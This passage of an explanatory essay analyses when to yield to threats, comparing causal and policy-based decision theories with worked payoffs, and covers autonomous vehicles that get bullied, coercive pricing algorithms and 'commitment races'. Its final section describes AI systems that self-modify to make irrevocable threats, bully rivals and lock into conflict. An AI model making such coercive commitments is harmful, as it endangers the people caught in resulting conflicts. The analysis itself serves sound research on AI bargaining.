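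Now suppose a person is as unresponsive as the boulder and would threaten the target whether or not he expected them to yield. Call him an unconditional committer, even though he does the damage only if the target refuses. A responsive threatener makes a threat only if he expects the target to yield. Refusing keeps responsive threateners away, but against an unconditional committer it only gets the target hurt.

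### The break-even share

Suppose that a target that always yields would receive r threats from responsive threateners and u threats from unconditional committers. Yielding costs it (r + u)P and refusing costs it uL, so refusing is better if

u/(r + u) < P/L

With P = 10 and L = 100, this is the same one-in-ten threshold that applied to a functional decision theorist facing blackmail. The table shows total losses per 100 threats that a yielding target would receive. The last column is for a target that pays 30% of the time, just too rarely for a responsive threatener with K = 5 to profit.

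| Unconditional threats | Always pays | Always refuses | Pays 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 365 |
| 10 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 730 |
| 30 in 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,190 |

When 30% of the threats are unconditional, always refusing triples the target's losses. Paying some of the time raises the break-even share of unconditional threats from 10% to about 14%, which is still below 30%.

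The break-even share falls as the damage grows. If L were 1,000 and the demand were still 10, refusing would be better only if fewer than one threat in a hundred were unconditional. Refusal is therefore hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened damage is very large.

Refusal is easier to justify if responsive threateners demand more. Someone who knows he is dealing with a causal reasoner might ask for 90, while an unconditional committer asks everyone for 10. Yielding then loses 90r + 10u and refusing loses 100u, so refusing is better whenever responsive threats outnumber unconditional ones. If 30 of 100 threats are unconditional, yielding loses 6,600 and refusing still loses 3,000.

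The share is also hard to measure. A target that refuses hears only from unconditional committers, so as far as it can tell, refusing never prevents anything. In the top row of the table, it receives five threats, loses 500 and can see that paying all five would have cost 50, but it can't see the 95 threats that its refusal prevented. A target that pays receives all 100, but doesn't know which ones would have stopped if it had refused. The best evidence would come from comparing targets that pay with similar targets that refuse, but the comparison would mislead if the refusers were also poorer or better protected.

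### Lenders, bandits and people with other victims

A lender who says he will repossess a house unless the owner pays is giving a warning, like the landlord who evicts tenants. But an owner who always ignored such warnings would lose the house, so the calculation should count the lender with the unconditional committers.

Bandits who tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die are harder to classify. If the bandits would gain by killing the farmers and taking everything, they are giving a warning, and the farmers should probably give in. If the bandits would lose more in a fight than the wheat is worth to them, they are making a threat. The rule "don't give in to threats" is hard to apply here because the farmers have to guess which it is, and bandits who want to avoid a fight have good reason to pretend otherwise. With the usual figures, the farmers should give in if they think more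 than 10% of such bandits would attack anyway.

The definition of a threat can also cover people who think they are only defending themselves. A responder in the ultimatum game who announces that she will refuse $4 is telling the proposer that she will hurt him, at a cost to herself, unless he offers more. If he ignores everything that fits the definition, he offers $4 anyway, she refuses, and both get nothing. They can call his offer the provocation and her refusal the defence only if they agree on what a fair offer would have been.

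A threatener may also make his threat regardless of how one victim would respond, because of his other victims. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky's argument about a prisoner's dilemma with an extra option that leaves both players with −100. One player could threaten to use it unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect himself. But he would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, since a rock can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides without giving in to threats, because otherwise it would do worse than a rock. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

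The post replies that someone might have good reason to punish rocks, because it shows his other victims that turning into a rock won't save them. Suppose he threatens 100 targets and 95 pay. He collects 950 and spends 25 on carrying out the threat against the other five. If he let those five off, the 95 might stop paying, so the 25 is well spent.

A target that now switches to refusing loses 100 instead of 10, and the threatener still makes 940 − 30 = 910. His threats become unprofitable only when 33 or fewer of the 100 targets pay, so 62 of the 95 who now pay would have to switch. A causal reasoner counts only its own switch, so it pays. A policy-based agent also counts every target whose reasoning is similar enough to its own that they would all switch together. If it thinks at least 62 would switch, and that the threatener will foresee this, it should refuse. If it thinks only ten would,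 his threats would stay profitable and it should pay.

### Boulders that somebody pushed

If a target pays unconditional committers and refuses everyone else, responsive threateners will try to pass for unconditional ones. Schelling's engineer did something like this when he climbed down from the moving train, leaving the strikers nobody to bargain with. Companies do it when they send complaints to staff who have no authority to give refunds and never escalate calls. DiGiovanni suggests that powerful AI systems might make commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

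A target that tries to distinguish responsive threateners from unconditional committers can lose more than one that refuses everyone. Take the case with 95 responsive threateners and five unconditional committers. Suppose the target always recognises the five and pays them, but a disguise fools it half the time. A threatener with K = 5 needs only a one-third chance of payment, so all 95 disguise themselves as committers and make their threats. The target pays about half of them, which costs 475, and refuses the rest, which costs 4,750. With the 50 it pays the genuine committers, it loses 5,275, compared with 500 if it had refused everyone. If the disguise worked only 30% of the time, the 95 would make no threats and the target would lose just 50.

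A causal reasoner never has to make this judgement. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a wider class of agents who choose only by consequences, and so don't care whether someone maliciously created the options they face. A threatener can therefore collect from them without any pretence.

Supporters of the policy-based theories answer that the driver should consider what set the boulder rolling. If it was only weather and gravity, she should swerve. If someone pushed it because he expected drivers to swerve, she should treat it as his threat, even if he has gone home and was never thinking of her in particular. The same goes for someone who has deliberately changed his own preferences so that he would now enjoy doing the damage. His present self may be sincere, but his earlier self made the threat. The refusal is aimed at the person who decided to push, and if it works, it does so by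 making that decision less attractive.

This tells the driver what to do once she knows the boulder's history, but often she can't know it. Supporters also advise refusing any threat from someone whose payoffs you know nothing about. Taken literally, that advice would have her drive straight at any boulder that somebody might have pushed and any charging animal that somebody might have trained. If she instead swerves for anything that looks natural, her rivals have a reason to make their threats look natural. They also have a reason to avoid thinking about how others will respond, because then their commitments really don't depend on those responses.

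One reply is that a disguise stops working once enough people use it. If most of the ownerless-looking boulders on a road turn out to have owners, drivers will suspect them all, and hiding the owner will no longer help. A driver who can't tell the boulders apart has to go back to the break-even rule and treat them all alike. That may be the best she can do, but when pushed boulders are common enough, she will also crash into some natural ones.

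A demand can reveal that someone is behind a threat. If a boulder stops rolling when you transfer money to an account, someone obviously controls it. A threatener can therefore pass for an impersonal force most easily when no payment is involved, as in chicken, or when they can blame a law, a head office or the market. Even a demand for money doesn't prove that anyone is still responding to what targets do. Criminals might leave a program running that wipes computers unless the owners pay, and then go to prison, where they can't switch it off or collect the money. They wrote it because they expected people to pay, so the policy-based answer is to refuse. But they made that decision years ago, based on people in general, so anyone who receives the demand today again faces the question of how many others would refuse along with them.

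### Those who commit in ignorance

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), another forum post (ASI is artificial superintelligence), began by dismissing the whole problem. It argued that agents that behave like rocks are either as stupid as real rocks, and so powerless, or made by cleverer beings, who are then the real bargaining partners. It added that nobody can become a rock convincingly enough for rivals to know about it before they make their own commitments.

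Within days the writer had found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose your rule is to refuse all man-made rocks. You could add an exception for any rock whose maker committed himself without being influenced, even through a prediction, by whether your rule contains that exception. You would do better whenever you met one of these rocks, because you would lose 10 instead of 100. You wouldn't meet them any more often, since by definition the exception had no effect on their makers.

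This policy rewards the wrong people, although it looks like an improvement with no downside. A rival who thinks hard about how you will respond gets nothing, while one who commits to a threat without thinking about your response gets paid. Committing blindly is therefore a winning strategy for anyone who doesn't know that it wins.

The writer also sketched a possible way out. Even a simple mind might be influenced by what a much cleverer one would do, because the cleverer mind's decision may rest partly on simple considerations that both can follow. For example, you can guess that someone dislikes being pushed around without simulating her in detail. If this is right, few makers of rocks are as uninfluenced as the exception requires. Nobody knows how many are, and with these figures the target needs it to be fewer than one in ten.

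### The rock with "$9" painted on it

No decision theory, including logical decision theory (LDT), can do best against every opponent. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* proves this with a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both get what they named. Otherwise they get nothing. If one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the other does best by naming $1.

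Take any agent, X, and ask what it does against this rock.

- If X always names $1, the rock gets $9 from playing X. When X plays a copy of itself, it can average at most $5, because the two copies have equal prospects and at most $10 to share. So the rock does better against X than X does.
- If X sometimes names more than $1, it gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than $1 against the rock. A rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time.

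Either way, there is some opponent against whom another player would have done better than X.

Commenters on the post objected that this is like calling a lottery ticket a rational purchase because it won. A rock has no preferences and gains nothing from $9, and no one can choose to be such a rock. A logical decision theorist would pay a natural rock, but would refuse if you painted "$9" on yourself or built a robot that always named $9, because they would see what you had done.

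Another objection is that the game isn't "fair" in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because an opponent who gives $9 to a natural rock and nothing to an identical robot is responding to how the player came to name $9. The post's author replied that followers of any good decision theory will meet one another, so a class of problems that excludes those games leaves out something important. That seems right, though the result is less damaging to policy-based theories than the title suggests, since the proof applies equally to causal reasoners and everyone else.

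Accepting unfair demands only some of the time removes the rock's advantage, but the responder gets nothing whenever it refuses. Yudkowsky recommends accepting a robot's demand for $9 at most 55% of the time, provided you believe that somebody designed the robot. The designer then averages no more than $4.95, slightly less than a robot that asked for $5 would have earned. If simple programs reliably got $9, any agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to become one.

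An agent that can't tell designed rocks from natural ones would have to treat them all this way. Against a natural rock it would average 55 cents, instead of the dollar it would get by always naming $1.

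## Is yielding to an irrevocable threat a mistake or only bad luck?

A target that refuses threats does well because it receives few of them, but each time one arrives it loses 100 when it could have lost 10. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts should count when we judge its choice. Defenders of CDT say that someone who pays a committed threatener has chosen well from a bad set of options. Critics reply that a decision rule that attracts threats can't be the right one.

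### Riches for the irrational

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem. People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and they ask the two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose. The riches, he wrote, "were reserved for the irrational". He took this point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

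The same defence applies to threats. A blackmailer who leaves alone anyone he expects to refuse is rewarding the disposition to refuse. A target who has already been threatened can no longer get that reward. She will lose 10 if she gives in and 100 if she refuses, so she gives in.

James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), argues that a two-boxer can envy the one-boxer's opportunities without envying her choice. Similarly, someone who pays a blackmailer can wish the blackmailer had expected her to refuse and still be glad that she paid.

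Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept the moral about rewarding irrationality, but he concluded that they needn't. A predictor who changed sides might promise a million to anyone about to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If people believed him, making that choice would be excellent news and so rational under EDT, which makes the promise self-contradictory. An evidential reasoner can therefore never expect a predictor to reward what it considers irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff.

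### Which comparison is fair?

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a conversation between two game-show contestants. The predictor is 90% reliable, so Erica, who takes one box, would average $900,000 over many rounds, and Chloe, who takes both, would average $101,000. Chloe objects that Erica has more money in front of her. She proposes comparing the two choices over the same series of situations, where taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

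Chloe's test also works for threats. Suppose a target that always pays would receive 100 threats, and one that always refuses would receive five.

| | Total loss from paying | Total loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 threats that reach a refuser | 50 | 500 |
| The 100 threats that reach a payer | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Chloe would compare the figures within each row, and in both rows paying costs a tenth as much as refusing. Supporters of the policy-based theories compare the 1,000 that payers lose with the 500 that refusers lose, because an agent's way of choosing determines which row it ends up in. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so we can't use the arithmetic to decide between them.

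Erica, an evidential reasoner, also relies on Chloe's objection in one case. In an earlier game with two transparent boxes, another contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica saw an empty box and took the $1,000, so Fred ended up much richer. She says this doesn't show that she chose badly, because Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. A target who has read a blackmail letter can say the same about people who never got one.

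### A dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the case against refusing. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. (*The Journal of Philosophy* published Soares and Levinstein's paper on the theory in 2020.)

In Schwarz's first example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If he refused and exposed her blackmail, both would suffer, so he would rather pay, and she can count on that. If Donald had always been irrational enough to refuse, she would leave him alone. Schwarz accepts that Donald would be better off that way, but doesn't think this makes refusing rational.

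Schwarz then considers a smaller demand, in which you can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because you have already received the demand and can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

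A commenter replied that a functional decision theorist doesn't refuse in every case like this. As in Mechanical Blackmail, the choice depends on how often refusers get letters by mistake. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000 and everyone who would pay gets a letter, the theorist pays the dollar once more than one refuser in 100,000 gets a letter too. Schwarz answered that his objection needs only one possible case in which the theorist refuses. He is right, but the blackmailer in such a case has to be far more accurate than any human blackmailer.

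Schwarz also questions whether functional decision theorists do better overall. Anyone actually facing a blackmailer does better by paying. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime might prefer one that refuses, but this depends on the environment. If somebody punished functional decision theorists, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

His other objection is that functional decision theory considers what would happen if everyone who used it chose differently. Suppose a man would be miserable as a father but would prefer that to not existing. He has reason to believe that his own father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it implies that he should have them. A causal reasoner would stay childless and avoid the misery. Commenters replied that the father's choice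 can't have been quite the same, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz said that the example requires only evidence that it was the same.

He would protect Donald by changing what Donald wants. If Donald is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in, refusing is the best choice by causal reasoning too. With the usual figures, the satisfaction of refusing has to be worth more than 90 to him. A threatener who knows this has no reason to threaten him. One commenter objected that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its way of pursuing them, so we could no longer test decision theories against each other. That is a fair objection when comparing theories, but it gives an engineer no reason to avoid the method.

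### Acts, rules and characters

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. Refusing a threat that is certain to be carried out violates this principle, and he illustrates the problem with a more extreme case.

You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left one, she would have put nothing in either box. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person alive, so your choice will influence nobody.

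Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn. A rule of taking the left box almost always saves $100, and it kills you only if the predictor makes a mistake. Adopted in advance, the rule is a good gamble unless your life is worth more to you than $100 trillion trillion. Abram Demski, who works on policy-based theories, defended this answer in a comment. He said that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb, because a description of the problem must include how people come to be in it. MacAskill finds this standard unconvincing, since you already know which outcome has occurred.

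MacAskill thinks part of the dispute arises because the two sides are judging different things. CDT is a theory of which act is right, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which procedure would serve an agent best over its life. He suggests judging acts, rules and characters separately, each by its effects. Paying can then be the right act even though the right character to have is one that refuses. In that case, refusing is an irrational act that results from a character it was rational to have. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

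That phrase comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him completely irrational. He tells the robber to go ahead, and since threats can no longer influence him, the robber has no reason to carry them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he says and does under its influence is irrational.

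In another example, a man on an island is enslaved by someone with a bomb who always carries out his threats. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, and Parfit agrees that he should. But if the other man threatens him anyway, ignoring the threat will kill them both, and Parfit says that ignoring it would be irrational, however good the slave's reasons for acquiring the disposition.

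David Gauthier disagreed. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it was rational to adopt a plan of retaliation, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, he narrowed his view to say that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it.

By this test, the buyer in the hold-up problem should keep his promise to pay 80, because he will end up with 20 instead of nothing. A threatener whose demand fails should back down, because carrying out the threat leaves it with −5 instead of 0. A target that planned to refuse but is threatened anyway should also give in, because it would lose 100 by refusing, whereas without the plan it would have lost only 10. Gauthier's later view therefore supports keeping promises but not resisting a threat that has already arrived.

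Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a more general idea called resolute choice, in which people make a plan and stick to it even if they would choose differently when starting afresh. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) discusses such resolve alongside external devices that bind people. The usual objection to resolutely refusing a threat is that the plan was meant to deter threats, and it can no longer do so once one has been made. A resolute chooser can answer that if she were willing to drop the plan at that point, threateners would foresee this and the plan would never have deterred anyone.

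### With the letter in hand

In an exchange published by MIRI, the research institute where he and Yudkowsky worked, Soares goes further than Gauthier. He says that the whole point of a decision procedure is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. He also discusses a version of the earlier scandal letter that is about a termite infestation. Causal reasoners refuse to pay in that case too, but his reasoning also applies to threats.

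To decide whether to send a letter, a perfect predictor has to imagine the target reading it. If the imagined target refuses, the predictor doesn't send it, so no target ever receives the letter and refuses. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". By his reasoning, the target should refuse even when she seems to be holding the letter, because she can't yet be sure that she isn't in one of these impossible situations.

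When a commenter put a similar argument to Schwarz, he replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Cooper and colleagues' simulation argument gives the target a better reason to doubt that they are real, but only if the blackmailer actually runs a simulation.

The claim is also weaker if the blackmailer can make mistakes. Soares says that his termite example still works at 99% accuracy. That may be so, but someone who always refuses could then still receive a real letter, though rarely, and would bear part of the 500 in the table.

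Soares's anonymous correspondent made much the same point. He said that functional decision theory is best beforehand, but that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares replied that anyone who can commit to the theory should do so now. Soares believes he can simply act as he would have committed to act. He compares this to a diet, which fails if you skip it today and count on your future selves to keep to it.

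He also argues that if a causal reasoner can always blame its losses on bad options, nobody can criticise any agent for any choice, since every agent's decision theory determines what it chooses. But defenders of CDT can still use Chloe's test to criticise an agent that takes the worse of its options.

### Paying for a bet that loses

The defence so far depends on the claim that the causal reasoner never had a better option. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that such a reasoner could decline at no cost.

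A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average he gets $0.75 for his dollar and loses $0.25, whereas he would lose nothing by buying neither.

A causal buyer still buys. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability 50% or more. Because his choice can't change what is in that box, he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. Once he has paid, he realises that the box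 is probably empty.

In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, the buyer learns that she will make this offer on Tuesday, and she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He knows that otherwise he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

This is a stronger charge than that of yielding to threats, because it succeeds even on Chloe's test. In the situations he actually faces, the buyer loses $0.25 on average, when he could have lost nothing by walking away or earned at least $1.25 on average by buying the other box. The target of a committed threatener can only pay or lose ten times as much. The buyer also regrets his choice immediately, while the target has nothing to regret after paying.

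Defenders can reply that walking away fails the same test. If the seller has correctly predicted that he won't buy, both boxes are full and he is passing up $2. None of the three options looks best once he knows that he will take it. This makes the problem strange, but it doesn't explain why he should pick an option that loses money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several other replies, including that nobody could predict a careful causal reasoner this well. But the seller only has to predict better than chance. If she were right 60% of the time, she could put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still value one of the boxes at $1.10 or more, and she would pay out $0.88 on average. They mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and has won 61% more often than it has lost over about 2.2 million rounds. An AI system whose code the seller has read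 would be much easier to predict.

The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss and fills the boxes as before, the buyer gains $0.50 on average. But if she can see him toss the coin and empties both boxes when he does, tossing it causes him to lose his dollar. A causal buyer therefore won't toss it, and he goes back to buying whichever box looks better.

The seller made her prediction before either choice, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. So although some might say that CDT gives different advice on the two days because the buyer's position has changed, it hasn't. In Newcomb's problem the agent's position does change, because the agent can influence the prediction only up to a certain moment.

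CDT could also be modified to follow the plan it would have chosen on Monday. The buyer would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but he would still buy a box in the version of the case with only one choice. A more successful change lets him consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. The worst set for each box makes that box probably empty, so he buys neither. This version of CDT still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would also still pay a threatener that it knew had committed itself, because no uncertainty would remain.

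Oesterheld and Conitzer's example doesn't show that paying blackmailers is a mistake. They call it "devastating" for ordinary CDT, but a modified theory can decline the boxes and still pay blackmailers.

### What depends on the word "rational"

MacAskill and Soares would give much the same advice to someone designing an agent that nobody has studied yet. If few threateners commit unconditionally, both would recommend building an agent that refuses to give in. MacAskill would say that this agent has a good character but sometimes acts irrationally, while Soares would say that it acts rationally.

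Schwarz and Soares differ in practice about someone who has made no commitment and has just received a threat. Schwarz would pay the dollar, while Soares would refuse if the blackmailer was accurate enough. Causal and policy-based systems differ in the same way in Retro Blackmail, where the causal system keeps its old rules and pays, and the policy-based system installs the patch.

How a refuser is built also matters. Suppose 30% of threats come from threateners who commit unconditionally. A policy-based agent that knows this gives in, because refusing would triple its losses. An agent that refuses out of pride keeps refusing, unless its designer made its pride depend on who is making the threat.

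The theories may differ less often than these examples suggest. MacAskill points out that most predictors don't run anything like a copy of the agent's reasoning, and might go by nationality or past behaviour instead. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, its followers would treat such a prediction as just a correlation and choose as a causal reasoner does. Demski suggested that supporters could accept this. Those who did would also pay a blackmailer who chose his victims from general statistics about who pays.

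## Why would rivals hurry to commit against an AI known to reason causally?

A rival who knows that an AI system will give in to a committed threat can exploit this by committing to one, whether or not giving in is rational. But a causal system that foresees such threats will bind itself to refuse, so the rival's opportunity may not last. Each side therefore gains by committing before the other does.

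### How a rival finds out

A rival with a copy of the system's code can work out how the system would respond to each possible commitment and pick the one that has the best outcome for the rival. A rival without the code can test the system with small demands or look at its record.

Self-driving cars show how quickly people learn from a record of yielding. Their makers program many of them to yield whenever someone is in the way. This isn't causal reasoning, but other road users can take advantage of it just by knowing that the car will yield. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people play an online game with a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. The car that started closer had the right of way, and players earned more the faster they crossed. For one group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a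 collision. All 16 people in that group who pushed in once did so again, and one called the car "completely submissive".

In the other group, the car punished anyone who pushed in by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round. Of the 31 people who pushed in, 14 never did it again. The punishment also slowed the car down, so a causal reasoner would use it only if it expected to meet the same driver later.

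The same thing seems to happen on real roads. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", though one of the article's examples, driving around a stopped delivery truck, has little to do with resisting pushy drivers.

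Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried a remedy on a real vehicle, programming it to always keep some chance of not yielding. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. A person in the vehicle had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator and wouldn't otherwise have been so aggressive. The experiment had no vehicle that always yielded for comparison, and the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, so we can't tell how much the threat of not yielding helped.

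### Programs that exploit learners

Computer scientists studied this weakness long before there were self-driving taxis. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) looked at auctions of radio licences, where bidders may not talk to each other but can make threats through their bids. In an example from their *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, two bidders are competing for licence 63. One of them bids $13,000,037 for it and also raises the price of licence 37, which the other was about to win. The last digits of the bid link the two licences, so the other bidder can see that the raise on 37 is retaliation for competing for 63.

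Littman and Stone's test programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. If an opponent keeps playing the same way, such a program learns to play a best response. They matched these learners against a program called Bully, which chooses its action by the Stackelberg leader's rule and never changes it.

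In their version of chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Pairs of learners mostly averaged about 2.5 each, though learners that remembered their own last move averaged nearly 2.9 against each other. Bully averaged about 3.4 against both kinds of learner. The learners averaged about 1.5 against Bully, because they swerved 95% of the time and went straight only when they tried actions at random.

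Bully gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner's best response is to defect whatever Bully does. It also did badly against a copy of itself, because neither would swerve and both would get 1. Littman and Stone's other program, Godfather, proposed an outcome good for both sides and punished the opponent for departing from it. Two Godfathers would get 3 each.

Littman and Stone also noticed that looking stupid is an advantage in chicken. If each player is waiting for the other to learn, the one that holds off learning the longest wins, so the waiting is itself a game of chicken.

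Those programs played tiny games, but online shops now use software with some of the same features. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some large retailers can change their prices more often than their rivals and respond automatically to the rivals' changes. The faster firm has in effect committed to a rule for responding, and a slower firm has to choose its price with that rule in mind.

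In a later theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay consider a firm that designs its pricing rule to exploit this. The rival cares only about its short-term profits, so it can't take part in a cartel. The faster firm can still push prices up and earn more than its share of a cartel's profits, and customers may end up worse off than under a cartel. Simulations quickly reached the same result when the rival was a program that learned its prices by experience. MacKay said in WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (2026) that the research didn't examine which companies do this.

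Slow learning can also be profitable in pricing. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), a firm that learns too fast undercuts its rival, which leads the rival to cut its own prices sooner. A firm with a slower algorithm can keep prices high for longer, although the market still moves towards competition. Unlike in chicken, both firms can benefit, at their customers' expense.

### The commitment race

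A rival that can exploit a causal reasoner may be a causal reasoner itself. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls agents who choose only by consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In his account, when two of them meet, each wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, and perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

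An agent can become a follower just by working out what its rival has committed to, without observing it. Thinking harder about a rival can therefore leave an agent worse off, so it may prefer to commit while it is still ignorant.

The chicken payoffs show how strong this incentive is. Suppose Ada and Ben each have one chance to throw out the wheel, at the same moment, and can then see what the other did. Let t be the probability that Ben throws his out. Ada's average payoffs are:

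- Committing: (1 − t) × 1 + t × (−10) = 1 − 11t
- Waiting: (1 − t) × (−0.1) + t × (−1) = −0.1 − 0.9t

The −0.1 is each driver's expected payoff if both still have their wheels. The two payoffs are equal when t = 1.1/10.1, or about 0.11, so Ada should commit if she thinks Ben is less than 11% likely to do the same.

If Ben is a causal reasoner with no way to bind himself, t is 0. Ada gains 1.1 by committing, and they don't crash. The danger arises when both can commit. They would be safe if both knew that one always commits and the other always waits, but the payoffs don't determine which of them should commit. If neither has a claim to go first, each commits 11% of the time in equilibrium. They both throw out their wheels about 1.2% of the time, and they sometimes crash when neither has committed. Altogether they crash about 2% of the time instead of 1%, and each averages −0.2 instead of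 −0.1.

The result is worse if they have several chances to commit before they meet, because waiting is worth less when another round of the race follows.

| Chances to commit | Each driver's average | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 1.0% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | −0.54 | 5.4% |
| 10 | −0.80 | 8.0% |
| Very many | −1.00 | 10.0% |

With very many chances to commit, each driver averages −1, the same as always swerving for someone who has committed. Crashes cancel out the gains from committing first. If the payoff for a crash were −100 instead of −10, the drivers would commit less readily and crash at most 1% of the time, but with enough chances each would still average −1.

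These figures also assume that each driver estimates t correctly. If both underestimate it, they always crash, like the two updateless drivers who each expected the other to swerve.

### Commitments to be fair

Agents can also end up in conflict when neither is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each modify themselves early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas about what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

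Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource. A can use at most 50 of them, and B can use them all. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they claim about 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding about 17 more than its fair share.

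### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Throwing out a steering wheel is a crude commitment because it can't depend on what the other driver has done, whereas a commitment written in computer code can. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what other people have committed to. They suggest that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain, could work this way because their creators can't change them once they are running and anyone can read them.

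They illustrate the idea with Britain's letters of last resort, in which each new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. The letters are secret, but suppose enemy spies can read them. A letter ordering retaliation would ordinarily deter an attack. But if the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister writes such a letter, ordering retaliation would trigger the attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain had moved first, it could have announced that it would attack any enemy that planned to retaliate, and would otherwise not retaliate itself. Enemies would comply, and none of the submarines would need to stay on patrol.

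The same trick would defeat a causal reasoner's best defence, which is to install a device that makes it refuse to pay. Suppose the threatener has already committed to doing the damage if the system installs the device. The system would then lose 100 by installing it but only 10 by staying unprotected and paying, so it pays. This gives the threatener another reason to hurry, because the commitment works only if the system learns of it before protecting itself.

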